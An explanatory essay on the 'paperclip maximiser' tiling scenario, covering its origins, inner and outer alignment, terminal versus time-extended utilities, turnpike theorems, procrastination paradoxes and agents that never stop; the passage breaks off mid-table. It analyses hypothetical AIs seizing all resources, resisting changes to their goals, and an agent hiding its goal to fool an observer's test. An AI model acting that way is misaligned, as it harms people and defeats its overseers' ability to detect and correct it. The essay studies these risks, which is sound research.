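# Terminal-state goals and the scenario of an AI that tiles the universe

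## What is the tiling scenario, and what kind of goal does it assume?

The tiling scenario is a thought experiment about the risks of artificial intelligence. In it, an AI far more capable than any person or organisation has a goal that one particular arrangement of matter (the target configuration) satisfies better than any other. In the best-known version, that arrangement is a paperclip. The AI works out how to make paperclips efficiently and takes control of the matter and energy within its reach, until first the Earth and then growing regions of space contain only paperclips and the means of producing them. This kills all humans, even if the AI has no malice, because it can use the atoms in their bodies and in the things that keep them alive. The scenario is called "tiling" because the AI fills space with copies of one small object, as tiles cover a floor.

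Accounts differ on how the AI becomes powerful enough to do this. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a page on the Alignment Forum's wiki for AI safety researchers, describes an "intelligence explosion", in which the AI improves its own intelligence so that it can make more paperclips, and each improvement makes the next one easier. The page also describes a less dramatic possibility, in which society has already automated most of its work and the first AI of roughly human generality takes over the rest using a fairly narrow trick.

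### Where the scenario came from

Two people have a claim to originating the paperclip example. One is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The earliest public mention reported so far is in a message he sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, a discussion group for futurists. He referred in passing to "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips", without explaining the example or presenting it as new. He believes he wrote an earlier, fuller message, and in February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, but apparently no one has.

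The other is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, who presented a paper at a conference in Baden-Baden held from 28 July to 2 August 2003. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) used the paperclip example twice. He first used it to illustrate his claim that a superintelligence could have a completely arbitrary goal and would resist any attempt to change it. He later described the paperclip goal as the result of a design error, which leads the machine to turn the Earth, and then more and more of space, into "paperclip manufacturing facilities".

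Yudkowsky's message came more than four months before the conference, but authors submit conference papers well in advance, so Bostrom may have written his text before March. He cites two of Yudkowsky's works in it but credits nobody with the paperclips. Later attributions do not help much. According to its revision history, the Alignment Forum page first credited Bostrom, then conversations between the two men around 2003, and finally Yudkowsky's mailing-list message. In the surviving record, Yudkowsky was the first to mention the example in public and Bostrom was the first to spell it out, but it remains unclear who thought of it first.

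The idea is older than either text. In the 2003 edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report a suggestion by Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. A program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis (an unproved conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed) might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. It is unclear when Minsky first suggested this, and the Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* page attributes the idea to him only "possibly", in slightly different wording. K. Eric Drexler, whose doctoral committee Minsky chaired, recalled a conversation from about 1990 in which Minsky's example was a machine that tries to play perfect chess and turns the resources of the universe into computers. In his afterword to Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names*,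 Minsky (1984) had already warned against giving up responsibility for understanding exactly how machines will carry out our wishes. But he found such catastrophes hard to take seriously, because he expected people to test these systems thoroughly before using them.

Yudkowsky took up the Riemann example before he wrote about paperclips. It appears in *Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length text he launched on 15 June of that year.

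Unlike the paperclip maker, which values paperclips, Minsky's machine places no value on computers and uses them only as a means to a proof or a perfect game. The Alignment Forum's *Computronium* page describes the same outcome for a machine with a purely mathematical goal, which converts all available mass into computronium, a hypothetical arrangement of matter that computes as efficiently as matter can. So space could fill with copies of a thing either because the AI values it or because it is useful for something else. Bostrom's sentence fits the second case, since it describes factories spreading through space.

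### The smiling faces

The verb "to tile" occurs in a dispute between Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, but not in Bostrom's paper. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, had proposed a way to make such machines love people. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent ones as basic emotional values, so that human happiness rewards the more intelligent machines and unhappiness punishes them.

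In a draft of his 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky asked what such a machine would do with real power, and whether the galaxy would "end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard (2006) quoted that sentence in a message dated 5 June, so the example is at least that old.

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, found the example self-contradictory because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control a galaxy but too unintelligent to distinguish a tiny picture of a smile from a human face. He pointed out that even simple neural networks can learn that distinction. He also objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a system learns from rewards, with one particular type of neural network.

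Yudkowsky's answer distinguishes telling two things apart from deciding which of them counts. In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, he imagines a training set with three smiles labelled positive and a number of frowns, cats, boats and cars labelled negative. The system later meets molecular smiley faces, which were not in the training set. A rule that excludes them and a rule that includes them can both fit the training data perfectly. Many other rules fit too, because the number of possible rules is enormous. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Which of the rules that fit the data the system learns depends on its built-in biases, and these need not match what its makers had in mind.

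This answers the charge of contradiction. A person can tell the Mona Lisa from a living woman and still correctly say that both are smiling. In the same way, a machine could see every difference between a face and a molecular picture and still score them alike. The argument shows that a learned notion of "smile" could go wrong in this way, but it gives no estimate of how often that would happen. Hibbard could have replied that engineers would add the odd cases to the training set as negative examples, but Yudkowsky thinks that people cannot foresee most of those cases.

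Hibbard later gave up the proposal for another reason. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, he conceded that the machine would earn its reward by modifying humans to make them easier to satisfy, and he declared the argument about smiley faces moot.

### A goal that people chose, or one that nobody chose

Readers have drawn two different lessons from the paperclip scenario. On one reading, the AI's makers gave it a bad goal, either paperclips or something that amounted to paperclips, and the AI did what the goal required. AI safety researchers call this an outer alignment failure. On the other reading, the makers tried to give the AI a different goal, perhaps a good one, but training produced a system that pursues something else, which looks random to humans. Researchers call this an inner alignment failure.

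According to the Alignment Forum page, Yudkowsky has since stated that he meant the second. In December 2018 he described the original idea as a complete failure of alignment that leaves a superintelligence with a seemingly random utility function, which happens to get the most value per gram from tiny molecular structures shaped like paperclips. On this account, nobody wanted paperclips. The new name, "squiggle maximiser", therefore refers to an AI that fills the universe with a small pattern that means nothing to humans, and it avoids suggesting a factory owner who gave careless orders.

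The documents of 2003 neither confirm nor refute this account of what Yudkowsky intended. His message describes a machine devoted to paperclips, but the sentence about them doesn't explain why it has that goal. The Alignment Forum editors seem to have noticed this problem, since an earlier version of their note stated that inner alignment failure was the originally intended lesson, and a later edit attributed that claim to Yudkowsky. Bostrom's paper clearly attributes the paperclip goal to "a well-meaning team of programmers" who make a big mistake in designing the goal system, so people who took his story to be about a badly chosen goal did not misread him.

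The smiling faces fall between the two readings. Hibbard's engineers decide what to hard-wire, but they do not know its content, because a learning process supplied it. Yudkowsky also describes a case that belongs wholly to the first reading, because the learning succeeds and the goal itself is at fault. If the machine learned exactly which human expressions Hibbard would call smiles, it would behave well while it was weak, when pleasing its programmers was the only way it could produce smiles. Once it had the power, it would wire human faces into permanent smiles and make copies of them.

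The distinction matters a good deal for prevention. Better wording of the goal might help against the first failure but would do little against the second, where the system does not adopt the goal its makers wrote. The distinction matters less once the goal is in place, because a machine that values paperclips will make the same plans however it came to value them. Those plans depend on the form of the goal.

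### Utility functions and final goals

Discussions of the scenario usually describe the AI's goal with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, so that the agent can prefer outcomes with higher expected numbers. "Expected" has its meaning from probability theory. For each action *a*, the agent multiplies the utility of every outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

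EU(a) = Σ_o P(o | a) × U(o)

If utility is the number of paperclips, an action with an even chance of producing 100 paperclips or none has an expected utility of 50, so the agent prefers it to an action certain to produce 40. The *Paperclip maximizer* page on the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, gives a definition that also covers an agent that can't calculate perfectly. Of any two actions whose consequences it has evaluated, such an agent takes the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

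A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to achieve a final goal. The paperclip maker's final goal is paperclips, and its instrumental goals include steel, energy and a better design for itself. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom use these terms to argue that a superintelligent machine with almost any final goal, such as settling the Riemann hypothesis, would have the instrumental goal of acquiring resources. Later theorists have tried to prove this claim.

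The scenario also assumes that the AI's final goal stays the same while the AI changes everything else about itself. Bostrom argues that an agent judges its options by its current goals. If its top goal is X, and a change that made it want Y instead would make X less likely, then it has a reason to refuse the change. A paperclip maker that stopped caring about paperclips would make fewer of them, so it will not choose to stop caring. Bostrom restricts the argument to machines with a clearly identified top goal, and remarks that humans may not have one.

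Many writers say "terminal goal" or "terminal value" where Bostrom says "final goal"; the Alignment Forum page on computronium, for instance, glosses "terminal value" as "end-goal". A terminal goal is something the agent wants for its own sake, as when an AI wants steel in order to make paperclips but wants paperclips for no further reason. In "terminal state", "terminal" refers to time and means the last state of the world that counts. The two senses are independent. An agent may value for its own sake something that goes on all the time, such as music playing. It may also want a particular state at a particular date only as a means to something else, as a builder wants the bricks on site by Monday. Saying that an AI has "a terminal goal of paperclips" therefore doesn't imply that it cares about how things end up, though the phrase can easily be misread that way.

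"Tiling" has a different meaning in work on self-modifying AI, where "tiling agents" build successors like themselves, so that one design repeats in each generation. Such an agent could have any goal, including one that leaves the universe almost untouched.

### Three ways to count paperclips

Let s_t be the state of the world at time t, T the horizon (the last time that counts), and N(s) the number of paperclips in state s. A goal about paperclips can take at least three forms.

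A terminal-state utility depends only on how the world is at the horizon:

U = u(s_T), and for paperclips U = N(s_T)

Paperclips that exist at time T count. Those that existed earlier and have since rusted away add nothing.

A time-extended utility adds up the value of the world's state over a period:

U = Σ_t u(s_t), and for paperclips U = Σ_t N(s_t), with t running from 0 to T

Every paperclip now counts once for every moment at which it exists.

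A history utility may depend on anything in the whole course of events, including the agent's own actions a_t:

U = u(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, …, s_T)

An example of a history utility is the number of paperclips the agent has made, whether or not they still exist. A single state of the world may not be enough to determine that number, and paperclips made by others do not add to it. The history form is the most general of the three. A terminal-state utility is a history utility that ignores everything before the last moment, and a time-extended utility is one that can be written as a sum over moments. Decision theory does not require such a sum, only one number for each outcome, and an outcome can be an entire future.

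A toy case with five seconds and three possible plans shows how far the forms can disagree.

| Plan | Paperclips present in seconds 1 to 5 | Terminal-state: number at the end | Time-extended: sum over the seconds | History: number the agent made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make four at once and keep them | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Build machinery first, then make nine in the last second | 0, 0, 0, 0, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
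| Make three every second and melt down the previous three | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 15 | 15 |

The terminal-state agent builds machinery, the time-extended agent makes its four paperclips immediately, and the agent that counts its own output keeps melting paperclips down and remaking them. The description "an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible" could fit any of the three.

The standard definition is more exact than that. On the LessWrong page, the agent's utility is linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds that each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If paperclip i lasts d_i seconds, then U = Σ_i d_i, which is the time-extended form under another description. Take three paperclips that all appear in the first second and last five, three and one seconds. Adding up their lifetimes gives 5 + 3 + 1 = 9. Counting the paperclips present in each second gives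 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1, again 9. "Linear" means that the trillionth paperclip-second is worth exactly as much as the first, so this agent never has enough. (If the universe lasts for ever the sum may be infinite for many different plans and will then fail to rank them, unless the definition adds a cut-off or gives later seconds less weight.)

The standard tiler is therefore a time-extended agent, although people often describe it as wanting an end state, a universe full of paperclips. It values a full universe because each second with the universe full adds more to the total than a second in any other state. It therefore prefers to fill the universe sooner and to keep it full.

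Other well-known wordings are looser. Bostrom's superintelligence has the goal "to manufacture as many paperclips as possible". Taken literally, this is a history utility, since a paperclip that is later melted still counts as manufactured. The Alignment Forum page describes a squiggle maximiser that increases the number of squiggles "in its collection", but it doesn't specify when to count them. Probably nobody intended these differences. The example was meant to show that a highly intelligent agent can have a worthless goal, and any of the three forms shows this.

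None of the three forms by itself implies repetition. Paperclip counts lead to copies of one object because each paperclip adds the same amount wherever it is and however many already exist, whether the agent counts at the end or all along. An agent that wanted as many different species as possible to be alive at the horizon, or in every year until then, would not be well served by copies of a single organism. A goal can also be lethal without favouring repetition. The Alignment Forum page gives the example of an AI that sets out to eliminate cancer and does so by vaporising every human being.

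## How would an agent that values only the final state act differently from one that values every moment?

If resources grow exponentially and both agents know when the time horizon ends, they behave identically for most of the time and differ only near the end. If either condition fails, they can differ much earlier, or not at all. A small model, made up for this purpose and not taken from the literature, shows why. Its figures illustrate how the two goals work and are not predictions about real systems.

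### Two agents with the same resources

Two agents, A and B, each start with one unit of resources. Resources invested in mines, factories and power plants grow at a continuous rate g, so one unit becomes e^(gt) units by time t. At any moment up to the horizon T, an agent can turn resources into target objects, one for one, but it cannot turn them back. The objects neither decay nor help produce anything. Agent A has a terminal-state utility, the number of objects at T. Agent B has a time-extended utility, the number of object-years up to T, so one object lasting ten years counts as much as ten objects lasting one year each.

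An agent that converts everything at time s gets e^(gs) objects, each of which then exists for T − s years. The two agents therefore maximise different expressions:

A: e^(gs)

B: (T − s)e^(gs)

A's expression rises with s up to T, so A waits until the last moment to convert. B's expression has the derivative [g(T − s) − 1]e^(gs), which is positive while more than 1/g years remain and negative after that, so B converts at T − 1/g. A short delay gives B more objects but shortens each object's existence by the length of the delay, and when less than 1/g years remain, the loss is larger than the gain. Neither agent does better by converting in stages, because the best time to convert is the same for every unit of resources.

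Take a growth rate of 0.1 a year, which doubles the stock about every seven years, and a horizon of 100 years.

| Year of conversion | Objects in year 100 (what A counts) | Object-years (what B counts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 50 | 148 | 7,421 |
| 80 | 2,981 | 59,619 |
| 90 | 8,103 | 81,031 |
| 95 | 13,360 | 66,799 |
| 100 | 22,026 | 0 |

Agent A, which values only the final state, converts its resources into target objects in year 100 and ends with about 22,026 objects and no object-years. Agent B, which values every moment, converts in year 90 and ends with about 8,103 objects and 81,031 object-years. For the first 90 years, both invest everything and make no target objects. A's plan is worthless to B because it produces no object-years, and B's plan gives A only 37% of the objects it could have had. That fraction is 1/e for any growth rate g and any horizon longer than 1/g.

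How long the two agents act differently depends on the growth rate, not the horizon. With growth of 0.1 a year, they differ only in the last ten years, even if the horizon is a million years. With growth of 0.01 a year, that period is 100 years. If the horizon is also 100 years, agent B, which values every moment, converts immediately, while agent A, which values only the final state, waits until the end.

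An agent whose history utility counts every object it has ever made would act like A in this model, because those objects never disappear.

### Risk, limits to growth and an uncertain end

Suppose unconverted stock decays at a rate h, while finished objects are safe, so the stock's net growth rate is g − h. A constant risk h of losing the whole stock has the same effect on expected numbers. A still waits until T unless h exceeds g, in which case it converts immediately. B converts at T − 1/(g − h), or immediately if that date has already passed.

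With h at 0.05, B converts in year 80 instead of year 90. With h at 0.09, B converts in year 0, while A still waits a century because it expects to end with 2.7 objects instead of one. So a danger to the stock, such as a rival or a government that might seize it, can make the agents act differently from the first day. If the same danger threatens finished objects equally, early conversion protects nothing, and A waits no matter how large the danger is.

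Growth could also stop in year 60, when the stock has reached 403 units. B then has no further reason to wait, so it converts and gets about 16,137 object-years. A gets 403 objects whether it converts in year 60, year 100 or any time in between, so some minor consideration will settle the date, such as whether more objects would be lost to rust than raw stock to theft. The two agents might behave identically throughout, or A might wait 40 years longer to convert.

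The two agents differ more when the percentage growth rate falls over time but never reaches zero. An agent that spreads through space at a constant speed encloses a volume proportional to the cube of the time, t³. B's expression becomes (T − s)s³, which is greatest when s is three quarters of T. Given ten billion years, B would convert after 7.5 billion, and A would wait another 2.5 billion.

The two probably differ even more than this suggests, because it still assumes that conversion ends growth. An expanding agent needs only enough equipment at the frontier to keep going, so B could start converting the interior almost immediately while the frontier moved on. A would have no reason to hurry. The long period of identical behaviour depends on exponential growth, where every unit the agent leaves unconverted adds to the growth.

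So far, both agents have known the date of the horizon. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to fall at any moment in the century, and that A finds out only when it arrives. The expected number of objects at the end is then the average number over the century, or total object-years divided by 100. A's expected utility is therefore B's utility divided by 100, so A makes the same plans as B. If instead the end has the same chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet come, A's expected utility is a sum over time that gives later years less weight. Piunovskiy (2021), in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*, describes it as well known that discounting can be interpreted as a random horizon of this kind.

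The contrast between A and B therefore requires a date that the agent knows. The well-known statements of the paperclip goal do not give one.

### Postponing for ever

If B instead has no horizon and discounts the future at a rate d, an object-year t years from now counts e^(−dt) times as much as one today. Converting at time s is then worth e^((g − d)s)/d. If the discount rate exceeds the growth rate, B converts immediately. If growth exceeds the discount rate, converting later is always worth more, so B never has a reason to stop waiting. With g at 0.1 and d at 0.05, for example, conversion is worth 20 in year 0, 33 in year 10 and 2,968 in year 100.

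Slower growth removes the problem. If resources grow as t³, the value of converting at time s is proportional to s³e^(−ds), which is greatest at s = 3/d. That is year 60 for a discount rate of 0.05 and year 3,000,000 for a rate of one in a million. The growth rate of t³ is 3/t, which falls over time, and B converts when it reaches d. Because nothing travels faster than light, an agent that expands through space can't grow exponentially for ever, so this cause of endless postponement is more a feature of the mathematical model than a problem for a physical tiler.

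Postponing for ever cannot maximize the utility function, because a plan never to convert produces no objects and is the worst plan available. There is no best plan, since for any conversion date some later date is better. An agent can still do very well by comparing whole plans and settling for a good one, such as converting in year 1,000, but if it keeps comparing "now" with "a little later" and always takes the better of the two, it never converts and gets nothing.

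This kind of postponement can happen even when the reward is bounded. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives an example, which it summarizes as "Immortal agents are lazy". An agent receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k if it first takes a certain action in cycle k. The reward is 0.5 in cycle 2 and 0.99 in cycle 100, and it never reaches 1. An agent with a lifetime of m cycles should wait until cycle m to act. As m goes to infinity, so does the best time to act, so the agent never acts and ends with zero, although it could have come as close to 1 as it liked.

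Economists met the same problem in the 1960s. *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model* (Shiell 2005) explains what Tjalling Koopmans called the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". A planner gives future people the same weight as present people, and the population grows exponentially. Saving now allows a burst of consumption later, and more people will enjoy it the longer the planner waits. The planner therefore always gains by waiting, and in the limit saves everything. The discussion recorded in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* concludes more generally that, over an endless future, some discount rates leave no utility function to maximise.

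Some people have used this paradox to argue that we should discount the future. Rendall (2018) rejects that argument in *Discounting and the Paradox of the Indefinitely Postponed Splurge*. He holds that people who gave all times equal weight, or only tried to, could never get trapped in endless saving, and that the real problem is our inability to foresee the end of the world. This seems right about planners who compare whole plans, because they would rank endless saving last. His argument is less reassuring about a machine built to compare only the next step with the present one.

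A horizon that keeps moving away has a similar effect. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) contrasts a fixed lifetime, after which no reward counts, with a constant horizon, which is always the same number of steps ahead. An agent with a fixed lifetime sticks to its plans, but one with a constant horizon may keep revising them.

In the two-agent model, suppose A always cares about the state of the world 20 years from now. It will always plan to convert in 20 years, so it will never convert. B, which sums value over the next 20 years, will always plan to convert in ten. If B looked only eight years ahead, it would convert immediately, because eight is less than 1/g. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead also have a moving horizon. According to *Time Consistent Discounting*, this seems to cause serious trouble only rarely, presumably because most strategic games don't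 reward this kind of waiting.

### The procrastination paradox

AI safety researchers know endless postponement from a different puzzle, the "procrastination paradox". Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, wrote up work on it done mainly by Marcello Herreshoff, Jacob Hilton, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give the simplest statement. An agent has the goal that someone presses a certain button, and it does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing it faces exactly the same choice at the next step. It reasons as follows:

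1. Suppose I do not press the button now.
2. At the next step I will either press it or have found an argument that it will still get pressed later.
3. Either way it gets pressed, so I do not need to press it now.

Every later step is identical, so the agent never presses the button.

In the model without a horizon, B gains a little from each delay, but the button agent gains nothing by waiting. It goes wrong by trusting its later reasoning. It accepts whatever its successor proves as true, and each successor does the same with the next, without end.

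Results in mathematical logic by Gödel and Löb explain why such trust is dangerous. If a sufficiently strong formal system assumes that everything it proves is true, it is inconsistent and can prove anything. Having each agent in the chain use a different system and trust only the next one leads to another problem. Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong that if each theory in an infinite series extends ordinary arithmetic and proves that the next is sound, then all of them have only "nonstandard" models, which are interpretations that contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. In such an interpretation, "someone presses the button at some step" can be true even though nobody presses it at step 1, step 2 or any other ordinary step.

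An agent that does not trust itself in this way will press the button, because it can't prove that waiting is safe. But Fallenstein and Soares point out that the same agent also can't approve harmless changes to its own code. They describe a partial solution in which the agent discounts later steps. Events after a given step can then change the total only by a known amount, which shrinks for later steps, so the agent can check a claim about the whole future by checking finite stretches of it. The agent can then approve an unlimited series of rewrites by using a chain of theories and accepting one theory's proofs within another only for statements it can check this way.

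Fallenstein and Soares concede that it is unrealistic to assume an agent reasons about its surroundings through formal logic. But they think self-improving AIs will probably use some form of it when they want to be very sure of a property of a future version's code. They also expect similar problems in other frameworks, and they cite a design based on probabilities that runs into almost the same paradox. A sceptic could object that the paradox requires infinitely many steps, which no physical agent has. A known last step removes the puzzle, because the agent that reaches it has no successor to rely on and must press the button itself. It also gives A and B a definite date for conversion. Valuing a final state can therefore lead to endless delay only when no state is final.

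### The turnpike theorem

The two-agent model has only one kind of resource, so the agents have nothing to decide while they wait. A real agent would have to choose what to build, and the best mix of mines, power plants and robots is not obvious. Economists studied this problem for a whole economy in the 1950s and 1960s, and their central result is named after the turnpike, an American toll road.

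Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, quote the original comparison with road travel by Paul Samuelson and his co-authors. The best route between two distant places takes the fast road, "even if this means adding a little mileage at either end". If the places are close together and far from the fast road, the best route may not use it.

The version most relevant to agent A is by the economist Roy Radner (1961), who in *Prices and the Turnpike* considered growth paths that a planner judges only by their final state. He used the mathematician John von Neumann's model of a closed economy, one that makes all its own inputs. The economy has constant returns to scale, so twice the inputs give twice the outputs, and no natural resource runs short. Such an economy can expand all its stocks together in fixed proportions, up to a maximum rate. The path of balanced growth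 at that rate is the turnpike.

When the paper appeared again as *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal* (1973), its abstract gave two conditions as the most restrictive. First, the planner's preference over final states must be homogeneous, so that scaling up all the final stocks scales up the score in proportion. A count of paperclips meets this condition. Second, at the prices associated with balanced growth, the turnpike must be the only direction of growth that earns the maximum profit.

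Under these conditions, every best path stays close to balanced growth in all but a limited number of periods, and that limit doesn't depend on the path's length. If the limit is 44 periods, a best path of 100 periods spends at least 56 of them close to balanced growth, and one of a million periods spends at least 999,956.

The proof compares the best path with a simple alternative, using the prices that go with balanced growth to value all stocks. The total value grows by the maximum factor in each period on the turnpike, and by a smaller factor, say 5% smaller, in any period when the mix of stocks is noticeably different. A path that spends n periods away from the turnpike therefore ends with at most 0.95^n of the value that uninterrupted maximum growth would have given.

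The planner could instead discard whatever doesn't fit the balanced mix at the start and then grow at the maximum rate. Suppose this leaves a tenth of the initial value and, for simplicity, that the planner's score is just the final value. A best path must do at least as well, so 0.95^n must be at least 0.1, and n can be at most 44. The total number of periods cancels out of the comparison, so the limit stays the same for long paths.

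McKenzie's *Turnpike Theorems for a Generalized Leontief Model* (1963) generalised Radner's theorem to cases where several mixes of activity are equally profitable. In these cases, the best paths converge to the set that contains the balanced growth path, but not necessarily to that path itself.

The theorem means that agent A's target hardly affects the middle of its plan. An agent that wants paperclips at T and an agent that wants postage stamps at T would both spend most of their time building whatever industrial base grows fastest, and would start making paperclips or stamps only near the end. Until then, paperclips are useless to both agents except as parts of something else.

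Agents that value every moment can have turnpikes too, and the theorem does not compare A with B. Trélat and Zuazua prove a turnpike result for a class of problems in which a cost accumulates at every moment and the final state is fixed in advance. The best path moves quickly to a steady state, stays very near it, and leaves it shortly before the end. At time t, its distance from the steady state is at most a constant times (e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T − t))), where ν is a positive number that does not depend on the final time T. Their turnpike is the steady state with the lowest running cost, while Radner's is the path of fastest growth. In the two-agent model, B follows A's path for 90 years only because, until then, growth is also the best way to get object-years.

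Radner's assumptions describe an economy that never runs out of anything. An agent that can reach only a finite amount of matter could satisfy them only during its early expansion, if at all. Once matter becomes scarce, the theorem no longer applies, and the results for growth that slows or stops are a better guide.

### Early output and durability

An agent that values only the final state cares about earlier events only if they change how many objects exist at the end, while an agent that values every moment counts every year in which an object exists.

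This difference affects what the agents build. Suppose a sturdy object takes two units to make and lasts ten years, while a flimsy one takes one unit and lasts one year. A, which values only the final state, makes flimsy objects in year 100 because it gets 22,026 of them, compared with 11,013 sturdy ones. B, which values every moment, makes sturdy objects in year 90 and gets about 40,515 object-years. The most it could get from flimsy objects is about 19,930 object-years, by making them in year 99.

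Neither agent cares whether the objects last beyond T, because B's sum stops there as well. B pays for durability only up to its horizon. (Whether either agent would stop working once it had its objects is another matter.)

If we drop the rule that objects can't be turned back into resources, both agents would melt down almost every paperclip they found while growth was fast, even though B values paperclips at every moment. Suppose they find one in year 10, with 10% growth and 90 years to go. If they leave it alone, A counts one paperclip at the end and B counts 90 object-years. If they melt it down, each unit of resources they recover will yield 8,103 objects for A by year 100, or about 29,810 object-years for B. So A melts the paperclip if it can recover more than 1/8,103 of a unit, and B does so if it can recover more than about 1/331.

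B may have other reasons to wait that this model leaves out. For instance, the same resources might achieve more in a colder universe.

### What an observer could detect, and when

In the basic model, an observer would see no difference between the two agents' behavior before year 90. By then each agent controls 8,103 times its starting resources, so the evidence comes too late to help anyone restrain a dangerous agent while it is weak.

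An observer who doesn't know an agent's horizon also can't tell from the date of conversion whether the agent is A or B. A with a horizon of 100 years converts in year 100, and so does B with a horizon of 110 years. The agent's later behavior provides the evidence, because B will guard and repair its objects for another ten years, while A's utility no longer depends on anything that happens.

An observer could learn more, and sooner, by offering the agents a choice. In year 50, one unit of resources is worth 148 final objects to A and 546 object-years to B. The observer could offer each agent ready-made objects, which will last until year 100, in exchange for one unit. B would accept 11 or more objects, since each gives it 50 object-years, but A would refuse fewer than 149. An offer of 20 objects would therefore distinguish the agents 40 years before their ordinary behaviour does.

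The test works only if the agent has no reason to hide its goal. A could pass as B by accepting 20 objects for one unit, and would lose only about 128 (0.6%) of the 22,026 objects it could have had at the end.

Other signs could appear early. If the stock is in serious danger and finished objects are safe, B converts at once and A does not. If growth slows down or stops, B begins well before A has to. Plans for objects that fall apart just after a particular date would also point to an agent like A. None of these signs is conclusive, since an agent that values only the final state behaves like B if it is unsure when that state will come.

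Many goals might combine the two forms, with some value at every moment and an additional reward for the final state. Piunovskiy's theorem covers a class of these. He considers an agent that moves between a finite number of states, receives a reward at each step and discounts later rewards, and also receives a terminal reward that depends on the last state. There is a number K* such that, with more than K* steps to go, the agent chooses only actions that would be best if the process never ended. If only one such action exists in each state, then the terminal reward has no effect at all on what the agent does until the last K* steps. (Without discounting, the result needs a further condition and can fail.)

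Two such agents with the same rewards along the way would therefore act identically until near the end, even if they wanted completely different final states. The theorem can't be used to predict what A will do, because A receives no reward along the way, so every action is equally good in the endless version of the problem. For an agent with a mixed goal, though, even a complete record of its early actions may contain no information about the final state it is working towards.

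## Would the agent stop once the target state was reached?

An agent that wants ten paperclips in a box may keep working after it has put them there if it can't be certain it has succeeded. This applies to each of the several goals that "ten paperclips in a box" can describe. Such a goal still looks safer than that of the standard paperclip maker, which always gains from making another paperclip, because this agent gains nothing from an eleventh.

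### Reaching a state, meeting a deadline and keeping a state

Let G(s) be 1 if the box holds ten paperclips in state s, and 0 if it doesn't. A reach-once goal scores 1 if the box holds ten paperclips at any moment:

U = max_t G(s_t)

A deadline goal looks only at the horizon T:

U = G(s_T)

A keep goal counts every moment at which the box holds ten:

U = Σ_t G(s_t)

The reach-once goal is a history utility, the deadline goal is a terminal-state utility and the keep goal is a time-extended utility.

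Suppose for now that the agent always knows what is in the box. With the reach-once goal, its utility is fixed at 1 when the tenth paperclip drops in, and emptying the box afterwards would not lower it. With the deadline goal, an agent that fills the box early has to guard it until T, after which nothing can change its utility. With the keep goal, the agent has to maintain and protect the paperclips for as long as the sum runs, because paperclips rust, thieves may take them, and an asteroid will hit over a long enough period.

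The agent would not necessarily stop once it reached the target state. If every action then has the same utility, the utility function does not favour switching off, and the agent's behaviour depends on how its program breaks ties. It might take the first action on a list, or repeat the last thing it did. Any machines it has built would also keep running unless someone had arranged for them to stop. Designers who want the agent to halt have to build that in separately.

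### The cauldron and the million paperclips

A real agent is never quite certain that it has reached its target state. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discussed this problem in a 2017 talk at Google. The edited transcript, MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, takes its main example from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water and the broom will not stop. Soares imagines that the broom runs a program that scores a full cauldron as 1 and an empty one as 0, and looks for the action with the highest expected score.

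This score is capped at 1, unlike one that awards a point for every bucket, but the broom still overfills the cauldron because it maximises the expected score. If it is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full, it can still gain up to 0.001, and it will use any spare resources to get some of that. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim, so the broom fetches more water.

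In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom makes a similar argument about an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips. The AI can never be certain that it didn't hallucinate making them or that its memories are accurate, so it may always expect to gain more by acting further than by halting. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary for an online reading group on the book, gives a version with only ten paperclips. Bostrom calls the result "infrastructure profusion", meaning that the AI turns most resources into infrastructure at our expense. It would fill space with equipment for counting paperclips without making any more of them.

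### What another check is worth

A check helps only if it might reveal a mistake that the agent can still correct. Its value is therefore the probability that there is a mistake, times the probability that the check finds it, times the probability that the agent can correct it.

Suppose success is worth 1, the agent starts with a 1% doubt that it has reached the target state, and each check halves that doubt because the agent corrects any errors it finds.

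| Check | Doubt before | Doubt after | Gain in expected utility | Gain if a check costs 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.004 |
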